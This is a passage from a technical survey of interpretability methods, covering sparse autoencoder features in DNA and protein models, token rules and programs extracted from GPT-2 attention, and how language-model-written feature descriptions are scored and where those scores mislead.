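Evo 2 predicts the next base of DNA and learned from 9 trillion bases from all domains of life, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. The Arc Institute, which developed the model, worked with the interpretability company Goodfire to train an SAE on the model's 26th layer. The SAE converts 4,096 activations per base into 32,768 features. It keeps only the strongest feature activations across a batch of bases, so some bases can have more active features than others. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* explains that the researchers chose this layer because its features looked the most interesting on first inspection. Features in other layers may be harder to interpret.

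The researchers searched for features that were more active in DNA with a given annotation than in DNA without it, and also used Simon and Zou's F1 score. They found features for protein-coding regions, for boundaries between exons and introns, and for sites where transcription factors bind. Some features matched helices and sheets in the proteins that the DNA encodes, although the model reads only DNA.

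Feature 19746 in Evo 2 is active on prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterial genome. It is also active on CRISPR spacers, short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria keep between repeated sequences as a record of past infections. The feature remained active when the researchers scrambled the spacers, so they concluded that Evo 2 associates spacers with viruses and has not simply memorised viral sequences. But the feature could also be responding to the surrounding repeats, in which case "viral DNA" would be a misleading name for what activates it there.

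*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, tested the same feature on new genomes. The feature was learned without supervision, but its average score of 0.636 was fairly close to the 0.680 of a classifier trained on Evo 2, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Its performance varied widely between genomes, marking prophages cleanly in some and giving noisy or unrelated signals in others.

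Among 32,768 features, some will match almost any annotation in a small dataset by chance. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) used the same SAE and displayed its features on the same data used to select them, so it calls them only "descriptive candidate associations". Public examples are also selective. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* shows features that correspond to known concepts, so browsing it gives little idea of the other features.

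### Split, absorbed and merged features

Giving each feature one label can be a poor summary because a concept is often split among several features. For example, Simon and Zou found three features that are active in protein kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins. Each is active at a different place near the part of the enzyme that carries out the reaction, so each represents only part of the kinase concept.

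Hinjos and Urcelay's results suggest that such splitting is common. On the smaller ESM-2, a meta-neuron beat the best SAE feature on 104 of the 110 concepts. But in 94 of those cases, a combination of up to 20 SAE features did as well as the meta-neuron, so the SAE had usually kept the information about the concept but spread it across several features.

In absorption, a general feature is inactive on some examples that fit it because a more specific feature covers them. The penalty that keeps features sparse can cause this. Suppose ESM-2 represents a certain type of barrel-shaped protein as the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1, one for barrels in general and one for this type. An SAE with a feature for each vector needs two activations of 1, for a total of 2. A single feature of length 1 that points along the sum needs an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Training favours the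 single feature because it gives the same reconstruction with a smaller penalty. The general feature is then inactive on this type, and anyone who tests it will find unexplained gaps.

Two of Simon and Zou's own barrel features instead had a label that was too narrow. Three features matched the label for TonB-dependent receptors, a family of barrels in bacterial outer membranes, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the first was specific to that family. The other two were active on many kinds of barrel, including these receptors.

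A single feature can also merge several concepts. To prevent this, *ProtSAE* (2025) uses protein annotations while training the SAE, rather than only afterwards to name the features. This may give cleaner features, but their match with those annotations is weaker evidence that the protein model had separated the concepts by itself.

### Concepts missing from the database

The invented feature lost precision because it was "on" at residue 12. If residue 12 were a third metal-binding site that nobody had recorded, the feature would have been "on" at all three sites and nowhere else, and its F1 would be 1.

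Simon and Zou's feature 939 marks one residue in the Nudix box, a motif in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had a Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot. The exception had a very similar sequence around the marked residue, and another database, InterPro, listed a Nudix motif for it, so the apparent error was almost certainly an annotation missing from Swiss-Prot.

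Many patterns have no database entry. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that one of the main databases of short protein motifs listed only about 350 in 2025. An unlabelled feature could therefore be an unknown motif, a fragment of a known one, or nothing meaningful, and F1 can't distinguish these. Language models can describe such features in sentences. GPT-5 described all 16,384 features of an SAE for the protein model ESMC, according to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026).

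*RumiFold* (2026), a paper on a language model that predicts protein structures, uses a stricter rule for labels. A feature gets a label only if it predicts the concept on new proteins better than an untrained SAE of the same size does. By this rule, 13.7% of the features in one trained SAE have a label, compared with 1.1% in the untrained one. This control shows that training the SAE helped, while Simon and Zou's control with shuffled weights shows that training the protein model mattered. Neither control tests whether the protein model uses the features.

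### Whether the model uses a feature

A feature can match a motif perfectly and still have no effect on the model's predictions, because later layers may not use it. Simon and Zou tested their SAEs as a whole by replacing ESM-2's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measuring how much worse its predictions got. The six SAEs scored between 98.4% and 100% on a scale where 100% means the predictions got no worse and 0% is the result of replacing the activations with zeros, which is a very weak baseline.

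Simon and Zou tested a few features by steering, which means setting a feature to a chosen value and observing the model's output. Collagen has a glycine at every third residue, and three features were active on this pattern. The researchers gave ESM-2 a short sequence with one glycine and a hidden residue three places later. Raising the features at the visible glycine raised the predicted probability of glycine at the hidden position. In longer sequences, the effect continued through several repeats before fading.

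The three features with the highest F1 for glycine itself affected only the position where the researchers raised their activation. They marked glycine accurately but did not capture the repeating pattern. Simon and Zou tried only a few short sequences, and a glycine every third residue is among the simplest possible protein patterns.

Hinjos and Urcelay tried harder cases on the same small ESM-2. For each of four structures, they took the feature with the highest F1, held it at a fixed value and had ESM-2 repeatedly rewrite a short random sequence. They then used other programs to look for the structure in the rewritten sequence.

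| Structure | Result |
|---|---|
| Helix | Consistent improvement |
| Coiled coil (helices wound around each other) | Apparent gains were ordinary helices |
| Beta strand | Fell when the method also corrected unrealistic activations |
| Zinc finger (a fold held together by a zinc ion) | No complete motif in any sequence |

The zinc finger feature was the best detector of the four, with an F1 of 0.907. Its failure at control is good evidence that a high F1 doesn't make a feature useful for control, but weaker evidence that ESM-2 doesn't use the feature. The rewritten proteins did move closer to zinc fingers on a score for partial resemblance. As Hinjos and Urcelay point out, a helix depends mostly on nearby residues, while the other structures depend on distant residues fitting together. The method also pushed the feature at every residue it rewrote, whereas a real zinc finger may activate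 it at only a few. The rewriting also damaged the proteins' predicted folding, with or without the correction.

Results for text models are similar. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) scores each feature on how well the words associated with it match its activations, and separately on how well they match its effect on the generated text. Features with high effect scores were much better for steering, while those with high activation scores were relatively ineffective. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) likewise warns that a stronger match does not necessarily mean a larger effect. F1 against Swiss-Prot measures only the match. Other kinds of SAE may do better. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) reports that in antibody models, Ordered SAEs, which learn their features in a fixed order, reliably produced steerable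 features.

Removing a feature is a more direct test of whether the model relies on it. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) removed features from Geneformer and scGPT, two models that represent a cell by its genes. It then calculated the ratio of the effect on genes related to the feature's label to the effect on other genes. In Geneformer, the median ratio was 2.36, and 60% of the tested features had a ratio above 2. In scGPT, the median was 0.98, and none of the 50 tested features reached 2. The scGPT result may be unreliable because the researchers no longer had the original gene activity values and used 1 for every gene.

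The same test would suit the motif features of ESM-2 and Evo 2. A researcher could remove a zinc finger feature, hide one of the residues that bind the zinc, and measure how much the model's probability for the correct amino acid falls. If removing other, equally active features lowered that probability just as much, the zinc finger label would describe where the feature is active but not what the model uses it for.

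## Token rules for attention features in GPT-2

Ordinary text has no equivalent of Swiss-Prot's annotations, so researchers have looked for ways to write down the token patterns that activate a given part of a language model. They can infer the patterns from examples or calculate them from the model's weights.

### Neuron to Graph

Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, worked from examples. They studied a six-layer transformer with 3,072 neurons per layer and an activation function meant to make each neuron respond to only one thing. For each neuron, they took ten of the texts that activate it most strongly and processed them in four steps:

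1. Start from the token where the neuron is most active, and add earlier tokens one by one until the activation is at least half of what it was in the full text.
2. Replace each remaining token with a padding token, and record what share of the activation disappears. This share is the token's importance.
3. Ask a second language model, DistilBERT, for likely substitutes for the important tokens, and keep the ones that preserve more than half of the activation.
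4. Merge all the resulting strings into a graph, which a program reads backwards from the activating token. Unimportant tokens become placeholders that match any token.

One of the resulting graphs describes a neuron that is active on "except" when any of several other words comes before it.

Foote and colleagues measured a graph's fidelity by testing how well it predicted a neuron's activity on new text. They used ten more of the texts that most strongly activate the neuron, and counted the neuron as firing when its activation exceeded half of its maximum. They compared the graph with two lookup tables built from the same ten training texts. One lists every token on which the neuron fired, regardless of context, while the other also requires the five preceding tokens to match.

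| Layer | Graph precision | Graph recall | Graph F1 | F1, token alone | F1, token and five before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The graphs beat both tables in every layer, but by layer 5 most of their predicted firings are wrong. Foote and colleagues explain that later neurons often respond to abstract ideas, which can be expressed in more words than ten texts can cover. The placeholders are also rigid, since each matches exactly one token. A graph that includes a word two places back won't match the same word three places back unless it has another path for that distance.

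An earlier version of the work, *N2G* (2023), acknowledges that the test covers only the texts that activate a neuron most. The scores therefore measure how well a graph describes a neuron when it is most active, and the neuron may behave quite differently on ordinary text.

### Splitting a feature's activation into scores

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues calculated the patterns from the weights. They studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. For each position in the text, a head computes how much information to take from that position and each earlier one.

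Whole attention heads are hard to summarise because most do several unrelated things. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* estimates that this is true of at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues therefore trained a separate SAE with 2,048 features on the output of each head, and looked for rules that describe single features. For the vectors that enter each layer, they used an existing SAE with 24,576 features. The task is then to express one output feature in terms of the input features.

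Let xᵢ be the input vector at position i and t the current position. The head gives position i the weight

a(t, i) = exp(s(t, i)) / Σⱼ exp(s(t, j)), where s(t, i) = (W_Q xₜ) · (W_K xᵢ)

W_Q and W_K are learned matrices, and the sum covers all positions up to t. The head's output is the weighted sum of W_V xᵢ, where W_V is a third learned matrix.

Now replace each input vector with its SAE reconstruction, the sum of fₖ(xᵢ) dₖ, where fₖ is the activation of feature k and dₖ is its direction. Because s is a product of two sums, it becomes a sum over pairs of features:

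s(t, i) = Σ f_q(xₜ) × fₖ(xᵢ) × A(q, k), where A(q, k) = (W_Q d_q) · (W_K dₖ)

A(q, k) is the attention score of the pair. It measures how strongly feature q at the current position, the query feature, draws attention to feature k at another position, the key feature. If u is the direction that the SAE uses to detect the output feature, then

activation = ReLU( Σᵢ a(t, i) × Σₖ fₖ(xᵢ) × V(k) ), where V(k) = u · (W_V dₖ)

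The value score V(k) measures how much feature k raises or lowers the output feature once the head attends to k. Both scores come from the weights alone, so researchers can calculate them without running the model on any text. The formulas leave out any part of the input that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

### Skip-gram, absence and counting rules

If the attention score A(q, k) and the value score V(k) are both high, the output feature should be active whenever k appears before q. This is a skip-gram rule, such as "If ... then". If q also attends to a different key feature k′ with a negative value score, k′ suppresses the output feature, which gives an absence rule. Counting rules arise when the outcome depends on how often each key appears.

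All three can come from one set of scores. Suppose an output feature promotes the word "English", and the current token is "speak". The attention score from "speak" is 3 to "Canada", 4 to "Montreal" and 0 to every other token, including "speak" itself. The value scores are 2 for "Canada", −1 for "Montreal" and 0 for the rest, and every input feature has an activation of 1 where its token appears.

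| Text, ending at "speak" | Weight on "Canada" | Weight on "Montreal" | Weighted sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In Canada most people speak | 0.83 | – | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| In Montreal, Canada, most people speak | 0.25 | 0.68 | −0.18 | 0 |
| The same, with a neutral word for "Montreal" | 0.74 | – | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| The same, with "Montreal" and a second "Canada" | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

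In the first row, "Canada" has e³ ≈ 20.1 units of attention and the other four tokens have one each, so its weight is 20.1/24.1. In the second row, "Montreal" has e⁴ ≈ 54.6 units, and the absence rule cancels the skip-gram rule. About two thirds of the drop from 1.48 to 0 occurs because "Montreal" reduces the attention on "Canada", and the rest comes from the negative value score of "Montreal".

In the last row, a second "Canada" makes the feature active again, so the absence rule is also only approximate. In general, the feature follows a counting rule and is active when mentions of "Canada" outnumber mentions of "Montreal" by more than 1.36 to 1. The other two rules describe the cases where each word appears at most once.

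Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues found similar behaviour in GPT-2. One feature in the first layer is active at the end of web addresses, following the rule "[://] ... [com]", but not in addresses that contain "twitter". The attention score of "com" is 0.079 with "://" and 0.097 with "twitter", and the value scores are 0.119 and −0.007 respectively. Because the value score for "twitter" is close to zero, nearly all of its suppressing effect must come from drawing attention away from "://". Someone reading only the texts that activate this feature would probably call it "web addresses" and miss the exception.

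Another first-layer feature responds to repetition of the word "games". In four of the printed examples, the word appears four, three, two and two times, and the highest activations are 0.79, 0.63, 0.58 and 0.51 respectively. An attention head can produce this pattern if the marker at the start of the text receives most of the attention by default, because each further mention then draws more attention away from the marker.

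The formulas also predict an error called the skip-trigram bug. V(k) depends on the key but not on the query, so a head that attends to the same key from two different words promotes the same outputs for both. *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) illustrates this with "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay". A single head that learns both phrases also raises the probability of "keep ... at mind". A rule list taken from the weights should include such errors, but a list compiled from typical text would tend to miss them.

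### Choosing among 604 million pairs

With 24,576 input features, each output feature has about 604 million possible pairs of query and key features. To narrow these down, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues took the 100 key features with the highest value scores and, for each of these, the 100 query features with the highest attention scores. They then ranked the 10,000 pairs in two ways.

The first ranking uses only the weights and multiplies A(q, k) by V(k). The second multiplies each pair's attention score by an extra number m, which is set to 1, and measures how fast the output feature's activation changes as m changes. It averages this slope over a small set of training texts. Where the output feature is active, the slope for one text is

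Σᵢ a(t, i) × f_q(xₜ) × fₖ(xᵢ) × A(q, k) × (vᵢ − v̄)

Here vᵢ is the total value at position i (the inner sum in the activation formula), and v̄ is the attention-weighted average of these values. A pair that never occurs in the training texts gets a slope of zero, no matter how large its scores are.

The slope can also be small for a pair that matters a lot. In the text "In Canada most people speak", the pair of "speak" and "Canada" has a slope of 0.83. If the pair's attention score were 6 instead of 3, its score in the weight-based ranking would double from 6 to 12, but its slope would fall to 0.12 because "Canada" would already receive 99% of the attention. Gradient times input has the same saturation problem.

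The gradient ranking found more of the active cases with fewer pairs, but its precision was lower. This is probably because it ranks pairs that are common in real text higher, and those pairs also occur where the output feature is inactive.

### How well skip-gram rules predict a feature

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues sampled 100 features from each head. For each feature, they collected the 100 prefixes (texts cut off at a chosen token) with the highest activations and 100 random prefixes where the feature was inactive, then split them equally between fitting and evaluation. The appendix instead reports 150 of each, split equally into training, validation and test sets. Either way, the final test has about 100 prefixes per feature, and the feature is active on half of them.

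The rules predict that a feature is active if any pair on its list matches. The researchers conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of features well. Features in the early layers score best, while those in higher layers generally score worse and need more rules. The plotted average F1 scores are below 0.9 in every layer shown.

The baseline for these scores is a rule that always predicts "active". Because half of the test prefixes are active, this rule has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. An average F1 somewhat above 0.67 is a real improvement, but a much smaller one than if chance gave a score near zero. Longer lists also tend to have higher recall, because adding another "or" can never remove a correct match.

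The treatment of precision favours short lists, because a list that predicts no active cases gets a precision of 1. If four out of ten features have lists that never match, and the other six have a precision of 0.6, the average precision is 0.76. F1 avoids this problem because a list that never matches has a recall of zero.

A more serious limit is the choice of test cases. The active prefixes are the strongest available and the inactive ones are random, so the test covers nothing in between. Random text also contains few hard negatives, which resemble the pattern but don't activate the feature. For the web address feature, a random prefix will almost never end in "twitter.com", so the rule "[://] ... [com]" could get a perfect score even if it left out its main exception. According to the appendix, the test favours recall over precision for this reason. Adding prefixes that match the rule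 but have low activations would be a fairly easy way to fix this.

### How common absence rules are

The paper gives three figures for how many features have absence rules: over a fourth of first-layer features in the abstract, over a third of first-layer skip-gram features in the introduction, and the majority of skip-gram features in the results section. These figures are compatible. A plot in the appendix shows the share rising with depth, so the majority of skip-gram features across all layers can have absence rules even if the first layer has a smaller share. The two first-layer figures are lower limits, and they may also count different sets of features.

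All three figures use a generous definition, which counts a feature if, for its top pair of q and k, at least one other key feature has a higher attention score with q than k does and a negative value score. With 24,576 candidates, at least one will probably qualify in most cases. The definition also doesn't require the two keys to occur together or the suppression to be large. Depending on the layer, between 5 and 25% of texts that matched the skip-gram pattern also contained the distractor.

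Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether distractors have an effect by adding the distractor word one or more times to the beginning of texts that matched a first-layer rule. The average activation fell with each copy but remained well above zero, so most distractors seem to weaken a feature rather than switch it off. Some of the drop might come from the extra length, since any added word takes a little attention, as the neutral word did in the example above. Adding neutral words the same number of times would separate the two effects.

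### Reading the rules

First-layer rules are nearly rules about words, because the input vectors there contain only the token and its position. For one feature, the top pair is "If" with "then", which explains most of the feature's behaviour. Pairs further down the list, such as "Both" with position 69, are much harder to make sense of.

A list of 100 pairs might be easier to summarize than its length suggests. One feature's top pairs combine "vehicle", "vehicles" and "truck" with words such as "sober", "cruise" and "seat". If the list contains every combination of ten keys and ten queries, a reader needs only two lists of ten words. Otherwise, 100 separate rules are probably too many to remember, and the result is more like a lookup table than an explanation.

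In later layers, the input features have no exact translation into tokens. They depend on earlier attention layers, which would turn a rule into a longer one such as "[a] ... [b] ... [c]", and on MLP layers, which transform each position separately. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues suggest ignoring the MLP layers to get approximate rules. Their tests didn't need this approximation because they checked whether the input features themselves were active. The scores for later layers therefore apply to rules about SAE features. Using those rules on a new text requires running GPT-2 and the SAE first, and the fidelity of a plain-language version is unknown.

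The rules also assume that a single pair of features determines each match, although the attention formula adds up the contributions of many pairs. The features for "if" and "then" might raise the attention score while the features for their positions, if far apart, lower it. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which studies features from a relative of the SAE, offers some support for the assumption. In one example text, one pair of features had a much stronger interaction than any other. But the paper also separates out a term for tokens that a head attends to regardless of the query, which a list of pairs would express badly.

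Other methods analyze attention in different units. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds matching query and key features without an SAE or any training, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits attention into pairs of weight-matrix components. QK attributions, a method Anthropic researchers describe on the Transformer Circuits Thread, uses pairs of features to explain the attention in a single prompt, whereas the token rules apply across prompts.

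### Programs extracted from transformers

A program can show how a model combines features, which rules for single features don't. The easiest way to get such a program is to design the network to be convertible into one. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained modified transformers that convert into readable code. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts programs from another specially designed network, the Discrete Transformer.

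*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extracts programs from small GPT-2-style transformers. RASP is a programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. The first step expands attention into pairs, much as above, but uses tokens and positions instead of SAE features, so the terms have a meaning from the start. The translation is exact if fixed linear layers can replace the layers that rescale each vector. The program for a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string has 16,201,616 lines.

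The second step removes every part that has little effect on the output, which reduces this program to three lines that count the attention paid to each character and output the largest total. Huang and colleagues accept a program if it makes the same prediction as the model at every relevant position for at least 90% of inputs, so they measure fidelity directly.

Huang and colleagues trained models on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 150. They extracted short programs for all eight of the algorithmic tasks that models could handle at the greater length and for nine of the 14 formal languages. They extracted none for the six tasks and languages on which the models failed at greater lengths. One program checks brackets nested up to four deep with a counting rule that compares the shares of opening and closing brackets seen so far. The researchers think a whole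 language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program because its training data are so varied, though parts of it might.

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, did work with full language models, but described only where each head attends and not what it passes on. They showed a language model examples of a head's attention and asked it to write a Python function that predicts the attention from the text. They scored each function by the overlap between predicted and real attention:

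IoU = Σ min(real, predicted) / Σ max(real, predicted)

A score of 1 means identical attention. For GPT-2 small, the best program for each head averaged 0.69 according to the paper's main text and 0.61 according to its appendix. For 95.8% of the heads, the best program was written for a different head. Many of the best matches simply attend to the first token.

Unlike the skip-gram rules, these programs can replace the heads they describe. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, by as little as 16% on average. Hayes and colleagues could also replace 30 to 40% of heads without much loss on question-answering tests, and they take this as a sign that the programs capture nearly all of what those heads do. Their GPT-2 results make that doubtful, because deleting the same heads gave almost the same scores until about half of the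 model's heads were gone. On perplexity, which is more sensitive, the programs did better than deletion at every level tested in GPT-2 and Llama-3B, but in TinyLlama only after about a quarter of the heads had been replaced.

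## Sentences written by language models to describe features

A list of 100 token rules can predict a feature fairly well but be too long to read easily. A short description such as "mathematical terms" is much easier to read, and a language model can write one for every feature in a dictionary. A program runs the model being studied on a large body of text and collects passages where the feature is active. One language model, the explainer, reads these passages and briefly describes what they have in common. Another, the scorer, uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in new passages.

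OpenAI researchers introduced this pipeline in 2023 for single neurons in GPT-2, and others soon applied it to SAE features. An SAE often has 16,384 features or more, so people can check only a small fraction of the descriptions by hand. They rely on the scores for the rest, and also use them to compare SAEs.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

In the original method, simulation, the scorer predicts the feature's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, with tokens from all passages pooled.

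Detection is simpler. The scorer reads a whole passage and answers whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage carry marks, and the scorer answers whether the marked tokens fit the description. For both, the usual score is

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active passages accepted + share of inactive passages rejected)

so guessing scores 50%.

A pooled correlation can be hard to interpret. Suppose a feature's activations are 0, 8, 0, 0 on one passage and 0, 0, 0, 0 on another. A simulator that predicts 2 for every token in the first passage and 0 for every token in the second scores 0.38, even though its predictions don't distinguish the token that activates the feature from the others in its passage.

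All three scores test whether a description matches what activates a feature. Output-based tests instead raise the feature's activation and check whether the model's output changes as the description predicts.

### Random and hard negatives

Suppose a feature is active only on the word "theorem" and the explainer describes it as "mathematical terms". We test this description by detection, with 100 passages that contain "theorem" and 100 that don't. The scorer accepts all 100 passages that contain "theorem". If the other 100 are random text, few mention mathematics, and the scorer might wrongly accept two. If they are hard negatives, passages with words like "lemma" and "integral" but not "theorem", it might wrongly accept 90.

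| Inactive passages | Active passages accepted | Inactive passages rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 99% |
| Hard | 100 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 55% |

The description "the word 'theorem'" would score 100% on both tests, so random negatives hardly help distinguish the right description from one that is far too broad.

The 99% score is also a poor guide to performance on ordinary text. If one passage in 1,000 contains "theorem", a million passages include 1,000 that activate the feature. The scorer would accept all 1,000, plus 2% of the other 999,000, or 19,980. Fewer than 5% of the accepted passages would activate the feature.

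Hard negatives also have a drawback, because someone has to guess how the description might be wrong. Passages about lemmas show that "mathematical terms" is too broad, but it would take an unusual positive example to show that the feature is also active on a restaurant called Theorem. The 55% also doesn't measure the error rate on ordinary text, since we chose passages on which the description was likely to fail.

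Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) rank the evidence for a description similarly in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. Selected activating examples alone are weak evidence, correct predictions on new positive and negative examples are moderate evidence, and tests with hard negatives and counterexamples are stronger. However, random negatives are still common, and the test of GPT-2's token rules also used them.

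### High scores without reading the description

Even a high score on new examples may have little to do with the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for simple rules that could pass the usual tests by relying only on how the test items were built.

The main data came from Neuronpedia, a public database of features that stores the results of many fuzzing tests. In a passage where the feature is active, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum. An inactive passage has no active tokens, so the software marks random ones, as many as the average number of active tokens in the active passages, rounded up. That average includes active tokens below the 30% cutoff, so inactive passages get more marks. For GPT-2 small, they average 3.6 marks, compared with 1.9 in active passages.

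A rule can therefore answer "no" whenever a passage has the number of marks that the software gives to inactive passages, and "yes" otherwise. Chen compared this rule and a similar shortcut for simulation with language models that had read the descriptions:

| Test | Rule that ignores the description | Score of the rule | Score of the language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, GPT-2 small (balanced accuracy) | Count the marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
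| Fuzzing, Gemma-2-2B (balanced accuracy) | Count the marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Simulation, GPT-2 XL neurons (correlation) | Predict activity in the first five passages listed | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The counting rule has an unfair advantage, since it uses the number of marks in inactive passages. But a version that used only the unlabelled marks in each test still scored 0.902 on 500 new GPT-2 features, against 0.844 for the language models. Its result on Gemma was inconclusive. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them, but the same software reproduced the stored order of the items in all 2,030 tests.

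The way passages are prepared can also reveal where or whether a feature is active. Neuronpedia cuts its GPT-2 examples so that the strongest activation usually falls on the middle token. Predicting activity only on that token gave an average correlation of 0.732 in simulation. A newer version of the fuzzing software marks the same position in every inactive passage but in only 4.3% of active ones, and a rule that checks this position scored 0.978.

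These results show that the scores could have come from shortcuts. To test whether they did, Chen rebuilt the GPT-2 tests so that active and inactive passages had the same pattern of marks. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, while that of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001, so Llama had evidently not been counting marks. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted active passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked, so it may have used position, although those passages may also be harder to judge.

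Chen found no evidence that the shortcuts change which features rank highest, but the test was not very sensitive. When Chen planted a position cue in half of the features, the test missed the problem in all 200 trials.

A better control shuffles the descriptions, so that each feature gets one written for another feature. Chen cut new passages at random positions and ran a simulation with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers. The correlation was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Most of the 0.331 came from ranking the tokens within each passage correctly. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with the right descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones, so both models used the descriptions. Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence for a description only if it beats every simple rule on the same items and the score from a shuffled description does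 not.

Comparing a description with shuffled ones would not catch the mistake in the "theorem" example, because "mathematical terms" would easily score higher than a description of cooking words. A test also needs hard negatives. Even a high score does not show that the feature reflects anything the model learned. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite experiments in which, in several settings, SAEs for transformers with random weights had similar average scores to SAEs for trained transformers.

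### Shared descriptions and split concepts

Scoring features one at a time can't show how they relate to each other. Suppose a second feature is active only on "lemma" and also gets the description "mathematical terms". Each could score 99% against random negatives, but a reader couldn't tell from the description which of the two was active. Lamsiyah and colleagues call this descriptive collision. Researchers can find it by testing one feature's description on the passages that activate another.

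Two accurate descriptions can hide a badly divided concept. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a visual tool for finding such failures. In one case, an expert compared two features of Gemma-2-9B side by side. One was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and the other was active only on "state". The first feature appeared to cover every "sta" word except "state", an arbitrary exception. Each description was faithful to its own feature, so their scores did not reveal the problem. A hard negative containing "state" might have revealed the exception, but not that another feature covered it.

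Kim and colleagues asked three experts to sort all 16,384 features of one SAE. For each feature, a tool showed them activating passages, descriptions from three language models, and three scores for each description. Each expert labelled 138 to 168 features or pairs by hand in about two hours, and a classifier extended those labels to the rest.

In their final lists, the experts classed 45 to 51% of the features as well explained and 43 to 46% as having no coherent pattern. They placed only 18 to 57 features in badly split pairs. If these figures are roughly right, better sentences from the explainer would not help with most of the failures, because those features had no coherent pattern to describe.

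The figures are uncertain, though. One author, with help from a language model, made reference labels for the 233 features that at least one expert had sorted by hand. The experts' labels had F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.65 against these reference labels, averaged over five categories, while the classifier's had 0.23 to 0.29. The reference set contains many ambiguous features, so the classifier may have done better on the rest of the dictionary.

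Of the features with no coherent pattern, the experts identified 67 to 87%. Sorting by automatic scores alone identified 10% and classed 58% as well explained. A plausible sentence and an acceptable score were therefore poor evidence that a feature had a coherent pattern.

### Descriptions written from the feature's direction

Collecting activating passages takes a lot of computation, and researchers have to repeat it for every new SAE. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to describe a feature without any passages, using only the feature's direction in the SAE's decoder.

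The model reads a fixed prompt that asks for a description. At one layer, a program adds the feature's direction to the model's internal vectors:

h′ = h + α × n × v

Here h is the vector at one position in the prompt, n is the average length of these vectors, v is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, and α, normally 0.2, sets the strength. The later layers process the altered vectors, and the model writes its answer. Meng and colleagues trained those later layers on up to 48,000 features that already had descriptions on Neuronpedia, after filtering out poor ones.

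Another language model judged whether each new description agreed with the one on Neuronpedia. Descriptions from the best version, based on Gemma 3 27B, agreed for 52.3%, 80.5% and 56.1% of features in three test sets. Before training, the same model's descriptions agreed for at most 2.5%. Features in later layers were harder to describe. With 24,000 training examples, agreement on the first test set was 51.0% at layer 16 and 26.7% at layer 53. On a different SAE for the same layer, the best version reached 56.5 to 65.9% agreement without further training.

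Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with Neuronpedia's descriptions is not the same as correctness. Neuronpedia describes one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model wrote "forever". The trained model's description is better because the token with the highest activation is always "forever". This is one of several selected examples, so it doesn't show how often the trained model's description is better when the two disagree.

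Meng and colleagues argue that their method avoids superficial descriptions based on what the passages have in common. That claim seems too strong, because the model learned from descriptions that other models wrote from such passages, so it may have learned mainly to predict what an explainer would write. But it does respond to the direction itself. When the researchers added the directions for "love and enthusiasm" and "coffee and its contexts" together, the model wrote "love of coffee".

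### Checks on the SAE itself

A sentence can describe a feature accurately even if the feature is an accident of how the SAE was trained. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs several times on the same activations from different random starts. They ranked features by how much zeroing each one worsened the language model's predictions. In five of the ten language models they studied, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no close match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

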